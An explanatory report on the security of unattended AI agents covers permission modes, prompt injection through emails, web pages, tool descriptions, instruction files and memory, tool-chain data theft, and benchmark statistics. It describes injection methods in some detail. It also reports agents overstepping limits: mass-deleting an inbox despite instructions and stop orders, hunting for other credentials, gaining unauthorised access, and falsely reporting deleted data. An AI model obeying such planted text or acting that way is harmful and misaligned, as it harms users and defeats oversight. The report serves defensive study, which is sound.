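# Security of Unattended AI Agents: Prompt Injection, Unsafe Tool Chains and the Cost of Human Approval

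## How an agent acts, and what changes when nobody approves its steps

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can sort its owner's email from a machine at home. All three can stop and ask a person before a risky step, but they can also run without asking.

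An unattended agent acts without stopping for approval, either because nobody is present or because somebody has switched approval off. It must decide for itself which text to treat as instructions and which actions are safe. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in the web pages, emails and files that agents read, which is called prompt injection. Agents also cause damage when no attacker is involved.

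### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's Codex agent runs. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model has when it decides what to do next. For Codex this includes general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what commands may touch, the user's standing preferences, the current folder and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which requests one action such as reading a file or running a command. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness carries out the call, adds the output to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. A single turn can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

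The harness sits between the request and the action, so it is the natural place for a person or a rule to refuse the request. Injected instructions enter through the context. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), but the label only guides the model. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in the same context.

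The context also fills up, because each model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation passes a threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents the whole. An instruction lost in compaction no longer affects the agent.

Many of an agent's tools come from outside. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to them; Anthropic created it and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. An application connects to one or more MCP servers, gets each server's list of tools and calls them as needed. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the model finds and invokes tools on its own initiative. The specification recommends, with the word "SHOULD", that a human always be able to deny a call, but it requires no particular way of asking for approval.

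Outside tools weaken some protections that users may take for granted. According to Bolin, the sandbox that confines Codex's own commands does not cover MCP tools, whose servers have to supply their own guardrails. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex always asks before an MCP call if the tool is labeled destructive. But that safeguard depends on the tool's author labeling it accurately. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks that a tool's name and description fully match its effects.

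### Who decides on a tool call

Agent products offer a few ways to handle risky calls, usually called permission modes. The table lists the main ones, using the settings in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the OpenAI guide.

| Arrangement | What happens to a risky tool call | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The harness waits for a person's answer | Claude Code's Manual mode; Codex's "untrusted" policy, which lets file edits through |
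| Standing rules | The harness applies rules that a person wrote earlier | Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules |
| Automated review | A separate model allows or blocks the call | Claude Code's auto mode; Codex's Auto-review |
| No checks | The call runs at once | Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode; Codex's "yolo" option, which also removes the sandbox |
| Headless run | There is no screen to ask on, so the harness relies on settings made beforehand | Claude Code's "-p" runs; Codex's "exec" runs |

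These arrangements overlap. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching calls in every mode, including the one that skips all other checks, and an ask rule still prompts the user in auto mode. When rules conflict, the harness applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode, but by late November 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. It did so because of approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many actions pay less attention. Users accept 93% of prompts, by Anthropic's own count in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An agent in auto mode is close to unattended. It prompts the user only when a rule requires it or when the automated reviewer has blocked too many actions.

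By contrast, a headless Claude Code run (one with no screen) now starts in Manual if no mode was chosen. Since nobody can answer, the harness refuses whatever needs approval. To let those calls through, the user must write allow rules in advance or hand the decision to the reviewer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw similarly refuses by default any request that would normally bring up a prompt if no companion app is available to display it.

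### What a person does at a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point where the agent must wait for a person to approve or refuse. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the person sees the exact command with a short description and can answer yes, yes to all similar commands in future, or no. A plain "no" ends the turn.

In an incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. A person who understood the request could have reviewed that command in a few seconds. They could have noticed that it was strange to delete branches on the server when the user may have meant only those on a laptop, compared the command with the task, judged whether anyone could restore the branches, and stopped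 the run.

Without that person, the four jobs are split up. Recognising a strange request depends mainly on the model's training. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes training Claude to recognise injection patterns. In auto mode, a separate probe also scans incoming tool results and attaches a warning to suspicious ones, but the model still has to act on the warning.

When nobody approves an agent's steps, checking them against the task is left partly to training and partly to written instructions. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing. In the company's usage data, Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks. Pausing helps little if no one is there to reply, and auto mode can discourage it by nudging Claude to keep going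 without asking clarifying questions. The automated reviewer is meant to fill the gap by checking each call against what the user wrote.

Whether an action can be undone depends largely on where the agent works. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit most files in the project folder without review, because the history kept by version control lets a person inspect the changes later. Codex recommends write access for folders under version control and read-only access for the rest. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and shows the reviewer the result. A mailbox or a live database has no history of changes unless somebody has set one up.

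The harness and the systems around it are responsible for stopping the run. In an interactive session, auto mode pauses and brings the person back after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. In headless runs, Anthropic originally ended the process at that point, but under the current documentation Claude carries on working without running the blocked action. Outside the harness, there are logs and alarms. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes security software that flags unusual behaviour on a machine, an AI triage agent that reads Codex's logs to work out what the user and the agent intended, and a security team that reviews the analysis. This helps to contain and explain an incident, but the action has usually happened by then. Syed and colleagues include the delay in their definition of agentic AI, in which human oversight is far less frequent than action, and warn that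 errors may persist undetected across many steps.

### The inbox that an instruction did not protect

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, lost a large amount of email to her OpenClaw agent. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. Yue's real inbox was much bigger. It filled the agent's context and triggered compaction, and by Yue's account the instruction was lost in the process.

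The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows four messages to the agent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the first asking what it was doing and the last ordering it in capitals to stop, while it kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, stopped it by killing its processes.

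Fortune wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of messages. The screenshot fits the smaller loss better, since one command in it targets mail older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. The compaction explanation is Yue's own, though it matches how such systems work.

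Yue's rule was text in the context. It worked only while it stayed there and the model followed it, and no program checked either condition. The orders to stop had the same weakness, because a chat message affects an agent only after the harness passes it to the model and the model acts on it. Killing the process did not depend on the model. An instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas an enforced limit is a restriction applied by software outside the model, which the model cannot waive. Yan draws the same lesson from the incident and adds that human intervention may come too late once an agent has started.

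OpenClaw has an enforced check, an approvals file on the machine that executes the commands. According to its April 2026 documentation, that file is the "enforceable source of truth" regardless of what a session requests. The deletions in Yue's screenshot ran as commands that this check covers. If a rule in the file had required approval for them, each would have waited for an answer even if the original instruction had been lost. Anthropic warns of the same problem in Claude Code. Its automated reviewer follows limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time, and compaction can remove them. The company tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

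### How much depends on the agent's own programming

The claim that an unattended agent's security depends entirely on its own programming is useful only if "programming" means the model's training and the instructions it reads. The harness is a program too, so a broader meaning would include it.

On that reading, the claim is true of some real setups. When an agent runs with every check off on an ordinary laptop, with its owner's passwords and an open internet connection, the model is the only safeguard against acting on a bad decision. Yue's agent was in much the same position with the inbox.

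In some agents, restrictions can stay in place after approval is turned off, because the two are separate settings. OpenAI describes the sandbox as what Codex can technically do and the approval policy as when it must ask. A user can switch off every prompt and leave the sandbox on. Commands on a local machine then still cannot write outside the working folder or, by default, reach the network. Codex also makes its own configuration folder read-only, so an agent with write access to the project cannot loosen its own rules. In the cloud version, Codex removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists isolation in a container, a virtual machine or a similar sandbox as required for a fully unattended Claude Code run with checks off.

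Enforced limits can leave gaps. A deny rule on a shell command matches the text of the command, and Anthropic cautions that the same program called in a different form can get past it, so the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A container protects the rest of the machine but not its own contents. OpenAI warns that when an agent runs in a container with full access, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's credentials. Whether a limit holds therefore has to be tested for each action. If an agent's key can only read mail, the agent can't use it to delete a message, even if its training or instructions fail. Giving a program only the access its task needs is called least privilege. If the key can also delete mail and no rule blocks deletions, only the model's judgement can prevent an unwanted one.

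### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic groups the reasons an agent might do something dangerous into four categories. The first is overreach, where the agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user asked to achieve it, with no attacker involved. In one case from the company's log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Such behaviour is hard to spot because it looks like competent problem-solving.

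An agent makes an honest mistake when it has a false belief about what an action will affect. For example, it may take a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. These errors accumulate over a long run. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, said that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Agents can also report success when they have failed. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in realistic settings, describes agents reporting that they had deleted confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible.

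In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that redirects the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. The fourth cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not currently see this in practice. Events later in 2026 make that remark less reliable. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an attack that summer on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the attacker stole data over several days. Anthropic has since published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Unauthorised access alone does not prove that a model had its own goal, since an agent that ignores every boundary to complete an assigned task can leave the same traces.

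Smaller cases can also fit more than one category. The agent in Yue's inbox deleted mail that its owner had told it to leave alone, which looks like overreach, but if that instruction was no longer in its context, the agent was also mistaken about what it was allowed to do. The category matters when someone chooses a remedy. Training a model to resist planted instructions would not have helped Yue, whereas a rule that holds every deletion for approval works the same way under all four causes.

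## How text an agent reads becomes an instruction it follows

In a prompt injection, an agent receives an instruction from somebody with no right to give it, unlike Summer Yue's agent, which lost an instruction from its owner. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, coined the term in 2022, according to VentureBeat. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instruction to the model, and indirect when the instruction arrives in content that the agent reads during a task. Unattended agents mostly face the indirect kind, because much of their work is reading what other people wrote.

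The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes a typical case that OpenAI found while attacking its own browser agent. An attacker sends the user an email with an instruction hidden under the signature. The instruction is to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent reads the attacker's email, treats the hidden text as a valid instruction and resigns on the user's behalf. OpenAI says that since a security update in December 2025 the agent notices the hidden text and asks the user how to proceed, but an unattended agent has no user to ask.

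### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Before each step, the harness joins the whole context into one sequence of tokens, using special markers and role names to show where each part begins. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that nothing else distinguishes the parts. The model processes a stranger's email and its user's words through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that lets each token draw on the others. Developers have also trained the model to follow instructions in its context, so it is likely to follow them wherever they come from.

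Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. A developer can put a label in front of an email, but the label is also made of tokens, and the model has to learn how much weight to give it.

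A separate input would not fully solve the problem, because people want agents to act on what they read. A user may ask an agent to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation, or to deal with the requests in an inbox. The agent then has to infer what the user meant in order to decide which sentences to follow.

Some attacks contain no command. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared web pages that looked alike and reached the agent in the same way but phrased the hostile content differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the content against other sources when the page phrased it as an order, but accepted it when the page stated it as a fact. If an agent copies a false payment address into a report and someone pays it, the attacker gets the money even though the agent followed no instruction. A filter that looked only for instructions would miss such an attack.

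OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder objects that phishing exploits people's inattention, which training can reduce, whereas injection exploits a flaw in the models that only their makers can fix. Both points are fair, but the comparison also leaves out that thousands of agents may run the same model. Hofer and colleagues found that planted text tuned on one set of tasks also worked on other tasks, as long as the model stayed the same. So a text that fools one agent may well fool many others running the same model, whereas a scammer has to fool people one by one.

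### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers try to train models to give each message the authority that its source label indicates. They build conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and reward the model for answering as if the lower-ranked message were absent. Text from a tool result has no authority of its own in this ranking. OpenAI researchers described this method in 2024 and called it the "instruction hierarchy".

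OpenAI also trains its agents against an automated attacker, a language model that writes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the target agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises the injection and tries again. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the next version of the agent on it.

Such training appears to help a good deal. According to Anthropic's May 2026 figures, reported by VentureBeat, attackers without added safeguards to stop them succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against the company's browser agent when it ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 31.5% when it ran Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%.

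TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI measured a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on its sister model Terra and 2.94% on another, Luna. The direct and indirect attacks differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of ranking. But it fits the idea that a model can more easily refuse a user who openly contradicts the developer than notice a foreign instruction inside a document it was asked to use.

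Training can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, because it only changes how likely the model is to produce each response. The model still computes its next step from the whole sequence, including the planted text, and an attacker can keep trying wordings that differ from those in training. Some of the attacks that Hofer and colleagues generated were fluent claims of authority. Others surrounded the attacker's goal with near-gibberish that an algorithm had found by trial and error and that no human would think to write. OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging".

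A ranking also protects an agent only to the extent that its labels identify the real authors. If an attacker can write to a file that the agent treats as its user's standing instructions, the attacker's text gets the user's priority. Wei and colleagues measured this in OpenClaw.

### Where hostile text gets in

The April 2026 benchmark has 120 cases across five kinds of work, including software engineering, finance and law. Each case gives the agent a realistic workspace and a conversation of up to 64 turns. The hostile text appears only after more than 40 turns of ordinary work, in a skill file (a document that teaches the agent a procedure), an email from an apparently trusted sender, or a web page. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, and took the majority result of three runs.

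| Model, on OpenClaw | Skill file | Email | Web page | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55% | 37.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60% | 45% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 75% | 60% | 75% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers refined their texts against frontier models until they worked, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. The order of the columns matters more than the rates themselves. Every model was most vulnerable to the source it had most reason to trust. Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant overall, but its rates varied most between sources. It followed hostile web pages in one case out of five and hostile skill files in more than half.

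Results also varied somewhat between harnesses, though the gaps are small enough for chance to explain much of them. When Wei and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 on Nanobot, a lighter agent framework, email became the most dangerous source at 62.5%, ahead of skill files at 50%.

Web pages and emails are the easiest entry points for an attacker, who only has to publish a page or know an address. Calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts work the same way. On a public software project, anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request), and a coding agent that sorts new issues will read it. Attackers used an issue title this way against the coding tool Cline in 2026. Source code can also carry instructions. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a demonstration where text in a software library's code hijacked Claude Code and Codex while they were searching that code for security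 flaws, even with each product's automated reviewer running.

Tool descriptions reach the model before any of these, because the list of available tools is in the context from the start. An attacker who publishes a tool therefore writes directly into the context of every agent that connects to it. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that a poisoned description can steer an agent into misusing other, harmless tools even if the agent never calls the poisoned one.

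Checking a tool's description once is not enough either, because a server can show a harmless description until the user approves it and then change the text. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses this "rug pull" and counts more than 554,000 MCP tools in one public directory, Glama.

Project instruction files carry the most authority. Many coding agents look for a file named AGENTS.md in their working folder and follow it as guidance from the project's owner. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which let whoever holds them act as the logged-in user.

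Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any serious damage, and its researchers reproduced it on both Codex and Claude Code. They did not establish how the file got there. They guess that a compromised website made the browser save it, which a site can do for some file types without a click.

The reproduction shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does. The company argues that there is no bug to patch, since the browser is allowed to write to the Downloads folder and the agent is supposed to read instruction files. It advises users never to start an agent in that folder, and to read any unfamiliar instruction file before giving an agent access to it.

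An attacker can also plant the file through a software dependency, a third-party package that a project installs. NVIDIA's red team demonstrated this against Codex. NVIDIA notes that a malicious dependency already lets the attacker run code. The instruction file also lets the attacker influence the code that the agent goes on to write.

### Planted text that outlasts the session

Text on a web page affects the session in which the agent reads it, and its influence can weaken even within that session. Zhou and colleagues gave agents a 20-round task and a list of tools that included a poisoned one. The poisoned tool's description included an instruction to call it whenever a certain garbled string appeared, and the researchers inserted the string at different points.

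The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, ignored the planted rule from the start. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B obeyed it in some early rounds but soon almost never did. The rule stayed in the context throughout. When the researchers began the small model's reasoning with a few words recalling the rule, the model obeyed about 90% of the time in every round.

So the models had stopped using the text, and a reminder was enough to restore the effect. Zhou and colleagues then optimised the planted wording so that the models produced the reminder themselves. These are modest open models, and a stronger one might keep following a planted rule for longer without a reminder. A long session gives, at best, some accidental protection against planted instructions.

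Saving the text removes that protection. Many agents keep notes between sessions, in a memory store or in an instruction file they can edit. An agent might read a hostile page and follow its instruction to save a line that looks like a working preference. When the next session starts, the harness loads that line into a fresh context, near the start and next to preferences the user wrote.

Text that had the lowest rank as part of a web page now looks like the user's own, and nothing marks where it came from. The saved copy remains even if the attacker takes down the page or the user deletes the email that carried the text.

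Researchers have built attacks that work this way. In MINJA, which Zhao and colleagues describe, the attacker has no direct access to the memory store and uses the agent as any user might, sending ordinary-looking queries that lead it to save malicious records. When someone else later asks about a related subject, the agent retrieves those records and acts on them. Zhou and colleagues mention another attack that leaves text in memory or in a skill, where it has no effect until the agent receives a particular kind of request.

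Hostile text that an agent copies from a page into its notes matters most when nobody watches the agent. A person watching may notice an odd page or an unexpected change to the notes. If the agent runs again overnight, nobody sees it start from the altered notes, and the logs of that run don't contain the hostile page. An investigator would have to search earlier sessions to find where the text came from.

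A harness can prevent part of this by blocking the agent from writing to the files that instruct it, as Codex does with its own configuration folder. The same restriction doesn't work for a memory store, because the agent has to write to it for it to be useful.

### Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

The usual measure of resistance to injection is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate depends on how hard the attacker tried.

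The simplest way to measure how often agents follow instructions planted in the text they read is to test them on a fixed set of attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a team chat, and pairs ordinary user tasks with hostile ones in more than 900 combinations. For example, the user may ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the calendar to an outside server. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether an email went out or money moved, so the result doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

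A developer can adjust a defence until the attacks in a fixed set fail, and the score is then poor evidence of how well the defence stops new attacks.

Hofer and colleagues replaced AgentDojo's fixed texts with automated search on 80 of its task pairs. One method, GCG, needs access to the model's internals and changes the planted text token by token to make the response the attacker wants more likely. The other, TAP, only needs to be able to send the model text. An attacking model writes several versions, a judging model scores each from 1 to 10 on how far it moved the target model toward the attacker's goal, and the program drops the weak versions and develops the rest.

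TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time, or 30% on a measure that allows four attempts. The two GPT-5 figures must come from different counts, since four attempts with a 5% success rate could break at most 20% of the pairs.

Attack texts that Hofer and colleagues had tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5. This offers some protection, because an attacker has to practise on the target model or something close to it, but anyone can do that with a model sold to the public. More capable attacking models also wrote better attacks, although models with strict safety training sometimes refused to write them.

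*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, argues against testing defences with fixed attacks, because real attackers can study a defence after its release and design an attack to beat it. The researchers did this to twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users coax a model into producing forbidden content. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers tuned attacks to each defence, using automated search and human attackers, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

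A near-zero attack success rate on a benchmark therefore means little until someone has seriously tried to break that particular defence. Developers have since moved towards testing with stronger attackers. OpenAI tested its automated red-teaming model, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on indirect injection scenarios from a public competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A model that has withstood only human testers may therefore be much more vulnerable than it looks.

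Some tests now also measure how often attacks succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. In a November 2025 benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

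By July 2026, reported attack success rates were far lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

Later models seem to continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the company's most robust models to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes that model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

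These are the companies' own reports, even where an outside firm wrote the attacks, and their results can't be ranked against each other. VentureBeat points out that some reports count successful attempts, while others count scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which gives a higher number. OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered only attacks the company already knew, aimed at one kind of connection to outside services.

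### The Trajectory Labs test

The most direct comparison of two companies' agents is a test that one of the companies, Anthropic, paid Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to run. Anthropic published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 indirect injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. In real life, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data or login details.

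The testers used the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026. They gave both agents the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs had built, and ran each product once with its automated reviewer on and once with all checks off.

None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With the checks off, the average success rate across the three models was 0.09%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% in Full Access mode, which has no reviewer. These percentages are consistent with 720 runs per model in each mode, which would mean 42 and 137 successes against Sol and two in 2,160 runs against the Claude models with the checks off.

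Auto-review's reviewer and other safeguards stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked against Sol. Only two attacks succeeded against the Claude models, both without auto mode, and that split would occur by chance about one time in four if auto mode made no difference. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks well, but it provides very little evidence about what auto mode added.

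Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish it, and a company is less likely to publish a test that it loses. It is harder to judge whether the choice of attacks was fair. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Anthropic presents this as fair because the attacks were new to every model in the test. The choice arguably even favoured OpenAI, because attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on another Claude model than on a competitor's.

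But it also means that nobody adapted the attacks to the models being tested. Any weaknesses that Anthropic fixed after Opus 4.7 would make old attacks fail without making new ones harder to find. By the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, the zero measures how well attacks carry over from an older model. An attacker who practises on Opus 5 might do better, but the test doesn't show by how much.

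Anthropic states some limits itself. The shared connection left out the extra safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting, and the Claude models ran at a lower setting, "high". OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published. All of these models are also now out of date. The successor to Fable 5.1 came out on 9 November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

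Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He worried most about a malicious package whose setup instructions look like a normal part of the job. An agent that follows them is doing what its user asked, so a reviewer has little reason to object.

Later that month Johann Rehberger, a researcher in this field, reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. A reader of Willison (2026) noted that the model never mistakes the attacker's words for instructions in this attack, because the danger lies in the files around it, and Willison agreed. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure prompt injection or contradict the earlier zero, though the attack is just as bad for the machine's owner.

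### Small rates and many attempts

If each hostile attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the agent withstands *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the unguarded Claude models, with *p* at 0.09%, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be 1 − 0.9991^1000, or about 59%.

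| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Claude models, checks off) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.4% (roughly the most that zero in 720 allows) | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review) | 45% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 19.03% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access) | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

None of the 720 attempts against a model in auto mode succeeded. By the usual standard of statistical evidence, that result is consistent with any true success rate from zero to about 0.4%, the figure in the table. If the true rate were 0.4%, all 720 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty.

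That calculation assumes the 720 runs are independent, and they may not be. Each scenario ran ten times with the same planted text, and a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again. At the extreme, if all ten runs always came out the same, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and zero successful attacks in 72 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The correct upper limit lies somewhere between that and the earlier figure.

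The 0.09% is just as uncertain because it rests on two successes in 2,160 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.33%. The chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is therefore between 11% and 96%, with 59% as a fair central estimate.

The formula can also overstate the danger. From the 4.7% that Gray Swan measured for a single attempt on Opus 4.5, it predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because scenarios differ. If attacks never succeed in half of the scenarios and succeed one time in ten in the other half, the average for a single attempt is 5%, but the overall success rate can't exceed 50% however many attempts are made. An average rate does not show in how many of an agent's tasks attacks would never succeed.

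Attackers who learn from each failure make better attempts over time. A test that repeats the same text ten times does not measure that improvement.

The *n* in the formula counts only hostile attempts. An agent that reads a thousand web pages a day may not meet one in a month, so a rate of 0.09% may be a tolerable risk for one careful user. But an attacker who plants a text where a thousand unguarded agents will read it can expect to hijack about one of them at that rate, and it doesn't matter which one. Agents that read incoming mail are even more exposed, because anyone who has the address can raise *n* by sending another email.

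## How harmless tool calls combine into harmful ones

An agent that obeys planted text can do only what its tools allow. An attacker gains little by hijacking an agent that can only look up the weather. But most agents have many tools and feed the result of one call into the next, forming a tool chain. A chain can leak or destroy data even when every tool in it works as described.

### Reading, collecting and sending

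*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides one such theft into three phases: the agent reads planted text, collects private data and sends it out. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for the latest social media posts about a security conference. An attacker has published a post that names the conference, so the search returns it. The post contains a hidden instruction disguised as a routine diagnostic. The agent follows the instruction, opens a settings file containing the user's keys to other online services, and emails the contents to the attacker. The user gets the posts they asked for and sees nothing wrong.

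The search, file and email tools all do their normal jobs, and the attacker doesn't break into anything. The attacker needs only a place to publish the text and an address to receive the data, and doesn't have to know anything about the user's files. Much of the earlier research on MCP studied hostile servers, which a user first has to install. A scanner that looks for hostile servers would miss this attack because it doesn't use any.

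Zhao and colleagues trace the weakness to two gaps in MCP. First, it does not isolate content from tools, so a stranger's post can influence which tool runs next. Second, it does not enforce least privilege. Once a user has connected a file tool and an email tool, the agent can call both during any task, even one that needs neither, such as looking up posts. Closing either gap would have stopped the theft in the example.

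### How common the parts are

To find out how many real tools could serve in such a chain, the researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. A language model read the descriptions and three people checked its judgements, which left 5,666 tools that might read outside content, read private data or send data out. They then ran these tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and confirmed the risky behaviour in 1,062 of them. Those were 8.7% of all the tools collected, and they came from 370 of the servers (27.2%).

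| What the tool can do | Confirmed tools | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Read outside content | 487 | Social media servers (27.8% have such a tool) |
| Read private data | 406 | Development and testing servers (29.1%) |
| Send data out | 190 | Communication and email servers (37.0%) |

Some tools can do more than one of these things, so the rows add up to more than 1,062. The true share of usable tools is probably higher than 8.7%, because only tools that ran could be confirmed. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily get, and others needed elaborate supporting software. The percentage does not mean that 8.7% of tools are defective, since a capability such as sending email can be a tool's purpose.

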